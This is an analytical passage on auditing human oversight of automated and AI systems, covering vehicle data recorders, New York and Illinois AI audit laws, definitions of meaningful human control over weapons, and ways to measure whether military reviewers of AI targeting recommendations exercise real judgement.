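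Regulators had this use in mind. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, said the UN working group's task covers data that can establish why a crash happened and the state of both the driving system and the driver. The regulation also requires that stored data be protected against tampering, and an approval authority checks that each vehicle model meets the regulation before it goes on sale. National law determines who may read the data after a crash.

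Suppose that a recorder shows the following sequence from an invented crash:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System on |
| 14:31:05 | Transition demand |
| 14:31:11 | Driver turns the wheel; system off |
| 14:31:12 | Collision |

The recorder establishes who was in control but provides little evidence of how good that control was. Two inspectors would agree that the system was driving for 29 minutes and one second and that the driver was in control for the last second or so, but they could disagree about whether the driver had a real chance of avoiding the collision. The driver may have been looking at a phone until 14:31:05 and needed more than six seconds to understand the road.

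Even so, a similar recorder would settle some disputes about weapons, such as the one over the Kargu-2. In "last mile targeting", a log of when the operator selected the target, when the radio link was lost and when the weapon struck would show when a person could last have stopped it. Decision-support software is harder to audit this way because control never formally passes between the person and the software. A recorder built on the same principle would show 240 human approvals and no handover, which the ministry had already told the public.

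Recording requirements have spread beyond lane keeping. UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* adds detailed data on a vehicle's movements and sensors around events such as collisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group reported in 2026 that it had moved the guidance into the annexes of a broader regulation on automated driving, with two items unresolved. Sweden asked whether the older recorder rules in Regulation 157 would be brought into line. The spread suggests that manufacturers can tolerate the rules. It does not show how often the recorder has settled a dispute, and the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed that establishing liability was not the recorder's primary purpose.

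### New York's missing audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer who uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but the law does not bar employers from using a tool that selects some groups less often.

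Few employers published audit reports or notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched more widely and had found 44 reports by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

The students could not establish that nearly all employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law therefore does not cover an employer who says that a recruiter gives equal weight to an interview, and there is no formal way to challenge the employer's decision that it is not covered.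 *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an investigator who finds no report cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law or was never subject to it.

Employers in New York could avoid an audit by claiming human involvement, and they did not have to prove it. Two employers using identical software could have different legal duties because they described their hiring procedures differently. The Pentagon's directive can treat identical drones differently in much the same way, but it at least tells officials to document their reasons for an exemption, while New York's employers did not have to file theirs anywhere.

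The published audits may also make employers' results look better than they are. As a rule of thumb, American regulators become suspicious if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's, and nearly all the published audits were above that line. The researchers suspected that employers with worse results kept them private, because lawyers may consider non-compliance "less risky" than giving evidence to people who might sue, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. The city law's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, and a discrimination suit can cost far more.

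In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached it. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

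The second comparison matters more for military audits because both teams had the same material and came to very different conclusions. One likely reason is that the department did not use its formal enforcement workbook. It also did not consult the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Without the comptroller's review, the department's figure of one problem in 32 would have suggested that most employers were complying.

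### The Illinois audit law

Illinois requires a much tougher audit in its law on frontier AI, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published.

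Each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the auditor mainly checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, as the Act requires. This suits a field without an agreed standard, but a developer can make its audit easier by promising less. The Act limits this a little by listing ten subjects the framework must cover, such as how the developer assesses risks from using its own models internally.

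The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, along with a summary, within 30 days. It must keep the full text and, as far as secrecy permits, describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general can ask to see the report, although the Act seems to allow redactions even then. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

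The audit would mostly not cover military use of these models. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes certain attacks and crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but it excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Pentagon lawfully used a frontier model to nominate targets, the auditor would have no duty to ask how carefully anyone reviewed the nominations.

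### Which rules would work in secret

Much of this would still work in a classified setting. The ICO's criteria do not depend on publicity, since an inspector with clearance can read an officer's training record and check whether the officer's rejections took effect. Armed forces already use two-person rules for nuclear weapons. In the hypothetical army, having a second officer separately review all 240 nominations would increase the time required from eight officer-hours per shift to sixteen. If the army did not provide the extra hours, each review would shrink from two minutes to one, and two hurried reviews may be worse than one careful review.

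The ICO's criteria and the two-person rule are unsuitable for a ship under missile attack. A recorder like those in cars would still work, because it could log when an officer switched the defences to automatic and when someone switched them back.

The Illinois Act is the most useful model for handling secrets. Under the Act, a developer may require its auditor to work on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents. Defence ministries could impose the same conditions and also require security clearance. They could also adopt the Act's rule on explaining redactions, so that Parliament or Congress would at least know whether two missing pages concerned rejected nominations or radar frequencies.

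Rules that rely on complaints would transfer badly to military AI. Uber's drivers knew that they had lost access to the app, knew which company was responsible and could go to court. The family of someone killed in an air strike may not know which country fired, let alone whether software nominated the target. American courts have also generally refused to second-guess military targeting decisions. Even in New York, where applicants could complain by telephone on suspicion alone, the complaints system hardly worked. A military inspector would therefore have to choose cases from the files rather than wait for complaints.

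The lack of public data is another problem. Students could count missing audits in New York because they knew which employers were hiring and where the reports should have appeared. Outsiders have no list of the targeting systems an armed force uses, so they cannot count the ones without an audit. An inspector would therefore need a complete register of systems, including those officials had ruled out of scope and their reasons for doing so. Hiring audits also compare outcomes an employer can count, such as how many women and men the tool selected. In war, the most important figure is how many approved targets the software had misidentified, and the attacker may never learn it.

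The Illinois Act prohibits a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it is following its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A similar rule for defence would attach legal consequences to a false or misleading claim that "a human approves every strike". The rule would also need an enforcer who does not answer to the minister who made the claim.

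## How to write a testable definition of human involvement

A defence minister who wanted to promise something firmer than "a human approves every strike" could draw on more than a decade of attempts to say what "meaningful human control" requires. Most of the proposed conditions are sensible, but few are operational definitions that two inspectors would apply in the same way. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes meaningful human control as more a "control philosophy" than an actionable theory.

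### Control over each attack

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, after a British minister told Parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, letting a drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed the law's requirements.

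Some human sets the parameters of every weapon's mission, so Article 36 asked for control over each individual attack, on three conditions:

- *Information.* The operator and planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting any particular object as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- *Action.* A human operator starts the attack with a positive action.
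- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

The positive action is easy to observe, because a key press leaves a trace. An inspector can also find out who was formally accountable, though not whether anyone would face consequences. The information condition is only partly observable. A saved screen would show whether the software gave a reason for its nomination, but inspectors could still disagree about whether the reason was "adequate".

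In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), written for diplomats at the CCW, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes expanded the list. They named four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human action and a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Engineers can measure reliability in trials, and an inspector can compare what the user was told with what turned out to be true. "Timely" is much harder to check because Roff and Moyes allow it to mean anything from picoseconds to days. They also allow another system to intervene.

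Roff and Moyes are firmer that someone must apply the law at the tactical level, to each attack, and that a senior commander's general orders are no substitute. An inspector can check this from the orders. By this standard, Trump's order to start the war in Iran would not count as human control over the attacks on 13,000 targets. But Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the law does not settle how far apart the targets in one "attack" may be or how long it may last, so an army could try to call a whole eight-hour shift one attack.

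### Control in weapons that already exist

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from weapons already in service and objected to standards that no army has ever met. Scharre had coordinated the drafting of the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, and Horowitz later oversaw its 2023 update. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, had asked for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and some weapons, even one as simple as a thrown rock, cannot be stopped after release.

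A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre think this pilot has meaningful control. They contrast the pilot with a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and so fires a weapon without knowing anything about the target. They derive three components of control:

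- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

The last component produces test reports and training records. The information component is partly observable, as in Article 36's version, but "conscious" describes the operator's state of mind. The officer who reviews 240 nominations in a shift could resemble either the pilot or the person watching the bulb, and a list of approvals would look the same in both cases. Horowitz and Scharre also left open whether control should apply to each individual attack. The next month, their think tank's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (CNAS, 2015) took no position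 on whether states should adopt the concept.

### Five levels of control

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) abandon the idea of a single standard for all weapons. They want human control to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, ensure that someone can be held responsible, and keep decisions about people's lives with a moral agent. The level of control needed depends on the weapon and its use, and they grade it on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

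| Level | Who does what | Where they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects targets and starts any attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| L2 | A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses | Everywhere, as the default |
| L3 | A program selects targets and a human must approve before the attack | Planned targets, or changing targets in a fully structured setting such as the high seas, when poor communications rule out L1 and L2 |
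| L4 | A program selects and engages targets while a human can override it | Purely defensive systems that target only materiel |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks targets under goals set beforehand | Nowhere, unless tight limits on area and time make each decision reliably traceable to a human |

States would have to agree internationally on any exception to L1 and L2. An earlier version, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, writes the exceptions as "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it behaves, and the "then" part sets the level. For instance, if a system defends a crewed ship, then L4 may be enough. Inspectors could check most of the "if" part from orders, coordinates and software settings.

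The levels are less clear-cut. If the software sends the officer nominations one at a time to approve or reject, the officer works at L3, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider too exposed to automation bias to be a general policy. If the screen instead lists all 240 nominations and the officer ticks some of them, the army could claim L2, the default. This change might make the review worse, because ticking boxes on a list is quick.

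A list of conditions that must all hold avoids a problem with numerical scores, which can stay high even when one essential condition fails. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted sum of how well a state understands a system (0.25), predicts it (0.25), can override it (0.30), has time to intervene (0.10) and can audit it afterwards (0.10). If each part runs from zero to one, a system that leaves no time to intervene could still score 0.90, even though nobody would have time to use the override. The paper calls the weights illustrative and reports finding no published weights for this set of dimensions.

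### Objections to the phrase

Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that "meaningful human control" has not yet produced a clear and enforceable standard. He examines a list that the UN Secretary-General compiled from states' submissions in 2024. According to the list, humans should have sufficient information, exercise the judgement that international humanitarian law requires, and be able to limit a system's targets, area and duration, change its mission and switch it off. Zamani objects that this mixes legal duties with technical features and overlooks differences between weapons. For example, operators cannot recall some munitions after launch, but it is fairly easy to establish who launched them.

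Zamani would use the concept mainly to shape legal reviews and design rules before deployment. He is probably right about the phrase, but his remedy would leave all 240 of the officer's approvals unexamined. An army can set separate conditions for each system, which answers both his point about differences between weapons and the Pentagon's case for flexible wording.

Holland Michel worries about controls that nobody uses, and a definition can address this by requiring users to take specific actions. If an officer must open an image before approving a strike, leaving it closed is a breach. Holland Michel would also have investigators ask after an incident whether the user was attentive, trusted the AI uncritically or blindly dismissed it. Checking that the required actions were taken cannot answer this, because an officer can open an image without studying it.

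The philosopher Jovana Davidovic raises a more serious objection for decision-support software in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). She considers AI agents, built on large language models, that merge sensor data and decide what reaches the commander. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld the video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor made the decision, but what the officer withheld explains it. Davidovic argues that human judgement must at least help to explain why a strike happened. Otherwise the final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing", and insisting on it distracts from better testing and other safeguards.

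Her argument defeats any definition that requires only a signature. It is weaker against one that requires the officer to see the original image and a report that the agent neither selected nor summarised, because the officer then has independent grounds to refuse. Such reports need analysts, though, and an army that bought the software to save analysts' time may not have enough.

### Command or control

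*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is the wrong thing to ask for. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose the method. The paper would extend this to machines, arguing that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful.

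In the paper's fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, but the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. It is already partway round when the commander approves the change. The paper treats this as mission command working well.

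Starting a detour before a human approves it is probably acceptable when the vehicle is carrying a casualty. But if the vehicle carried a missile and the "detour" were a new target, the log would show a human approving an attack that was already under way. Two inspectors could also disagree about whether the vehicle breached its order. The paper says it exceeded its limit, but the order only required it to send a notification, which it tried to do.

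Roff and Moyes had already rejected general orders as a substitute for judgement on each attack. Still, there is a strong case for relying on a commander's order when communications fail or decisions must be made in seconds. This is compatible with an audit if the order states its limits, specifies what the machine must do when it loses contact, and rules out approval after the fact.

### Seven fields

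The conditions that remain after these objections fit into a seven-field template, which an army would fill in separately for each system and type of mission.

| Field | What the entry must state | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | The act, and how many targets and weapons it covers | Treating a campaign as one attack |
| Role and rank of the decider | Post, minimum rank and training | Pointing to a president or a programmer |
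| Information shown | Each item, its maximum age, and who or what selected it | Showing a label without the evidence |
| Minimum time or maximum workload | Time per case, cases per shift, or both | Approving a list in bulk |
| Power to refuse | What happens after a refusal and who may reverse it | Resubmitting a target until someone agrees |
| Lapse of approval | The time limit and the events that cancel approval | Striking again under an old approval |
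| Exceptions and their authoriser | The circumstances, who decides, and for how long | Open-ended waivers |

Civilian tests of meaningful involvement already cover the reviewer's authority and information, and the CCW's five measures include limits on area and duration. The template mainly adds numbers, expiry dates and a named person for every exception.

The values depend on what the human is there to do. Davidovic's *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025) argues that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control. A named commander may be enough if the aim is only to have someone to hold responsible, but a reviewer who is there to catch the software's mistakes needs time and independent evidence.

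An army should fill in the template before it buys the software, because a system that does not log which images an officer opened cannot supply that evidence later. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through a scenario in which the Pentagon buys an AI targeting tool. It finds no fixed mechanism in the department's software acquisition pathway for verifying, before a programme leaves the planning phase, that human oversight is technically possible. A completed template could serve as that check.

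### Rewriting "a human approves every strike"

For the invented army with 240 nominations in a shift, the ministry could replace its sentence with the seven below, which can turn out to be false in many more ways. Their numbers are also invented, and a real army would have to use trials to set its own.

| Field | Testable sentence | Evidence that would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | One approval covers one target and one missile. | A launch with no approval, or two launches under one |
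| Role | The approver is a major or above who passed the targeting course in the past year. | A roster or training file that does not match the approver |
| Information | Before approving, the officer opens an image less than 30 minutes old, the software's reason for the nomination, and a report that the software did not select. | A screen log with an item unopened, or an older image |
| Time and workload | The officer spends at least three minutes on a nomination before approving it, and handles no more than 120 in a shift. | Two approvals by one officer less than three minutes apart, or a 121st nomination |
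| Refusal | After a refusal, nobody attacks the target unless new evidence arrives and a second officer approves. | A strike on a refused target with no new evidence on file |
| Lapse | Approval lapses after 20 minutes, or at once if anyone reports civilians at the target. | A launch 21 minutes after approval, or after such a report |
| Exceptions | Only the task-force commander may suspend these rules, in writing, in advance and for up to six hours. | A departure from the rules with no order, or with an order dated afterwards |

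Under the time rule, approving 240 nominations at three minutes each takes twelve hours, so the army must add a second officer or leave some targets alone. With two officers, each would spend at most six hours of the shift on the minimum reviews and have two hours for breaks and doubtful cases. Measuring the gap between approvals also stops an officer from opening ten files at once and approving all ten when the three minutes are up.

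The two inspectors who disagreed about the ministry's original claim would now agree about the second missile, which hit the building an hour after the first. It had no approval of its own, and the first approval had lapsed 40 minutes earlier.

For the public, the ministry could shorten this definition to two sentences that a minister could say in Parliament: "A trained officer, ranked major or above, approves each missile launch after reviewing a recent image and independent evidence for at least three minutes. The approval expires, and nobody may overrule a refusal without new evidence."

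### Rewriting the claim for a ship's defences

A missile flying at 300 metres per second that a ship's radar detects 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, so a three-minute review would leave the ship undefended. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that fire without a person approving each shot. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and watching in case they need to switch it off. A navy could therefore make testable promises about these controls instead of saying that "a human is always in control of the ship's defences".

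| Field | Testable sentence | Evidence that would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A person switches on automatic fire, which covers only objects within 10 kilometres whose speed, height and course match a stored missile profile. | Automatic fire that began without a command, or a shot outside the radius or profile |
| Role | That person is the captain or an officer whom the captain has named in writing. | A command from anyone else's account |
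| Information | In the minute before, the officer views a live radar picture with known airliners and friendly aircraft marked. | A display log with no such view, or a dead data feed |
| Workload | While automatic fire is on, one officer watches it and has no other duty. | A duty log or radio record that shows another task |
| Refusal | The officer can stop further shots within two seconds without asking anyone. | A drill in which stopping takes longer or needs permission |
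| Lapse | Automatic fire ends after 30 minutes, or when an airliner comes within 20 kilometres, unless the officer renews it. | A shot after either event without a renewal |
| Exceptions | Only the fleet commander may widen the limits, in writing and before activation. | Changed settings with no earlier order |

The navy could keep all of these promises and still kill the wrong people. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft in Iraq. If a friendly jet matched the profile the ship uses to identify missiles, the watching officer might have broken no rule, and the inspector would then look at whoever had approved the profile.

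Limits of this kind also don't make every autonomous weapon acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the Harpy NG, a munition that can patrol a set area for several hours searching for targets. Civilians may enter the area long after the commander has approved the mission. A half-hour patrol over open sea is easier to justify than an afternoon patrol over a town, but the template only requires the army to record which it has chosen.

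### The costs of precision

Exact rules can be wrong for a particular case. An infantry platoon under fire may need a missile within a minute. An officer who must spend three minutes on an obvious tank in an empty desert has less time for a house that might contain a family. A shorter minimum review time with a lower cap on workload would leave more room for discretion. The exceptions field also helps, but a commander could issue four six-hour suspensions a day, and the rules would never apply. The ministry should therefore publish the share of strikes that took place under an exception.

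Publishing some of the numbers would help an enemy. An opponent who knew the ship's missile profile could build a drone that flies too slowly to match it, and one who knew that approvals lapse after 20 minutes could keep its launchers moving. Governments already keep such details secret, and Article 36 noted in 2013 that Britain's rules of engagement were confidential. A government could publish which decision is covered, the role of the person who makes it, that person's power to refuse, and who can authorise exceptions. It could give the remaining values to an inspector with security clearance before the operation starts. Whether to publish the minimum review time is harder to decide. An enemy might use it to work out how many decoys would overwhelm the reviewers, but without it the public cannot know whether reviewers must take three minutes or only three seconds. Publishing it seems worth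 the risk for planned strikes, though probably not for air defence.

The hardest problem to avoid is that officers may comply in form only. An officer can open the three required items, look at a phone for three minutes and press "approve". Exact rules could even protect such an officer, who would have a perfect log to show a court. A vague duty of "appropriate care" at least lets the court ask whether the officer behaved reasonably, so an army that adopts the template should keep the general duty as well.

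## How to tell whether a human reviewer exercises judgement

An officer can follow every rule in the seven-field template without exercising judgement. To detect this, an army has to measure the reviewing itself. It could time each decision, or calculate the *override rate*, the share of the machine's recommendations that reviewers reject or change. It could also run a *seeded test*, in which testers plant recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewer catches. The seeded test is by far the best of these methods but also the hardest to run safely.

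### Two Patriot launches

In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew, who were fully in the loop, approved the launch. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the jet had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself and that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

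Ten days later another Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the software was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander told the crew to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A log would include a human order just before the launch, although nobody had decided to fire at that moment.

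The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators were "trained to trust the system's software". It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects in the Patriots' airspace at about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even good software is dangerous to trust. Suppose the software never misses a real missile and mistakes only one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. For every 10,000 friendly aircraft there would be 2.5 real missiles and one false alarm, so two in every seven alarms would be false.

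### Twenty seconds per target

*Lavender*, an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning system, also called Lavender, that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the software right about 90% of the time, and then began to rely on it heavily. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, mainly to check that the target was a man, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

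This check could catch the software's mistake only when it had marked a woman. It would miss a wrongly marked policeman or a man who shared a militant's name, and Abraham's sources mentioned both kinds of error.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of IHL and the army's own rules. This only partly answers the allegation, because officers can skip an examination that the army requires. The accounts of six anonymous officers also cannot establish how common 20-second reviews were. If the army stored the time of each approval, those records would provide much of the evidence needed to settle the matter.

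### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign in Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. An American senator wrote in a letter that more than 150 civilians died, while Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults.

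People had apparently approved this target many times. In his July letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) cited reporting that an analyst had questioned the building's status as early as 2019, and wrote that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Cohen reported for CNN the same month, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency". The warnings were inside the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

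These accounts are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed them. If they are right, Minab reflects worse on human approval than the Patriot shootdowns do, because the commanders went ahead despite a warning, whereas the Patriot crew had a minute to decide and a misleading screen.

Nobody disputes that AI played a role in the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that Maven helped to choose weapons as well as targets. According to Air Force Times, the system also uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike.

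No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude picked out the school. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified it and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" (quoted in Common Dreams). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign attributed the error to humans. The base would probably have been on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite images.

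Albergotti's sources were largely describing usual practice, so their account makes it unlikely that AI nominated the school but doesn't rule out a smaller role. For example, software that ranks targets could have moved an old entry up the queue, and an AI-drafted legal justification could have made the entry look recently checked. Both possibilities are speculation. The Pentagon's report might show whether either happened, but DeCamp (2026), summarising a Bloomberg story in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, writes that officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections.

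The congressional hearing of September 16, 2026 did not fill this gap. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: two from Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, the head of an institute on governance, and a researcher in applied ethics. None spoke for the Pentagon. Oliverio reported their warning that human approval may not be enough, but that warning is expert opinion about a risk. It cannot establish who looked at the school before the strike or for how long.

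### What happens when the machine disagrees

Unlike these cases, experiments can isolate how a person's answer changes when a machine contradicts it. Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two such experiments for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), the first with 135 students and the second with 423 people online. Participants played a drone operator. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians and of the devastation after drone strikes. Participants then saw a quick series of aerial photographs, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, followed by one of the photographs again without its mark. They said whether it showed enemies or civilians, heard a robot's answer, and could keep or change their own before deciding whether to fire a missile.

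The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to not much better than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference, although people trusted the most human-like version slightly more.

The design probably exaggerates how much a trained officer would defer. The participants were not soldiers, nobody could die, and they had no information except a fading memory of a photograph. A targeting officer can open a second image or call an analyst, if there is time. But an officer who has only a label and a map position is in much the same situation as Holbrook's students.

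Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify aircraft, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said the analyst or system was. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

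Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign participants' levels of knowledge, so their curve does not prove that a short course causes automation bias. The result is still awkward for armed forces, because the Pentagon's directive, JSP 936 and the UN drafts all rely on training.

In everyday use, an army could have officers classify each object before they see the software's label, as Holbrook's participants did. If the system stored the officer's answers from before and after the label appeared, an inspector could count how often the officer abandoned a correct answer. This would not stop officers from deferring to the software, since Holbrook's participants still did so after answering first.

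### Time per decision

Review time is the easiest thing to measure, because the software can log when a nomination appears and when the officer approves it. It works best for showing that a review could not have happened. If the software's reason for a nomination is 100 words long and the independent report is 300, reading both at 250 words a minute takes 96 seconds, and the officer still has to look at the image. An officer who approves the nomination after 20 seconds has not read the whole file.

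A long review may still be inattentive, because the time spent limits how much attention a reviewer could have given but doesn't show how much they gave. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have concentrated hard for their full minute and still acted on a wrong classification.

The times that governments publish are also usually for something other than the human review. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same document, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not say which step now takes seconds or how much of it is a person's review. The reviewer has almost no time to judge anything if the seconds include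 the review, but they may cover only the software's search and have no bearing on the reviewer.

An inspector can learn more from review times by looking at how they vary. A thoughtful reviewer should take longer over a difficult nomination, such as a van near a clinic, than over a tank in a field. An officer who spends between 115 and 125 seconds on every nomination is probably pacing the reviews by the clock. Times that shrink steadily over a shift suggest fatigue. These patterns justify a closer look at the officer, but they don't prove negligence, since experience also makes people faster.

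### Why the override rate misleads

A reviewer's override rate depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how many good nominations the reviewer rejects by mistake. This makes it an unreliable measure of independence, though people often use it as one because they assume that a reviewer who sometimes says no must be thinking.

Suppose that 10% of nominations are wrong, and that a careful reviewer catches 60% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. The override rate is then

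0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078, or 7.8%.

Now suppose that a second reviewer doesn't look at the files and rejects 7.8% of them at random. Out of 1,000 nominations, the two would produce these results on average:

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations rejected | 78 | 78 |
| Wrong nominations caught, out of 100 | 60 | 7.8 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 40 | 92.2 |
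| Good nominations rejected, out of 900 | 18 | 70.2 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 4.3% | 10% |

The careful reviewer approves 40% of the software's errors, while the reviewer who overrides at random approves 92.2%. Random overrides leave the approved list just as unreliable as the software's own list, yet a ministry could publish the same override rate for both reviewers.

The override rate can also change while the reviewer's skill and effort stay the same. If engineers improve the software so that only 2% of nominations are wrong, the careful reviewer's override rate falls from 7.8% to about 3.2%. That fall could equally mean that the software did not change and the reviewer stopped paying attention, and someone who sees only the rate cannot tell which happened.

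An override rate near zero can be informative if there is separate evidence of how often the software errs. If hand checks put the error rate at 10%, as Abraham's sources did for Lavender, an officer who approves all 240 nominations in a shift has probably approved about 24 wrong ones. The rate becomes more useful if experienced analysts re-examine a random sample of both approvals and rejections without knowing what the officer decided. But these analysts would be working from the same intelligence as the officer, and in Minab they might well have confirmed the target, as others apparently had for years.

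### How a seeded test works

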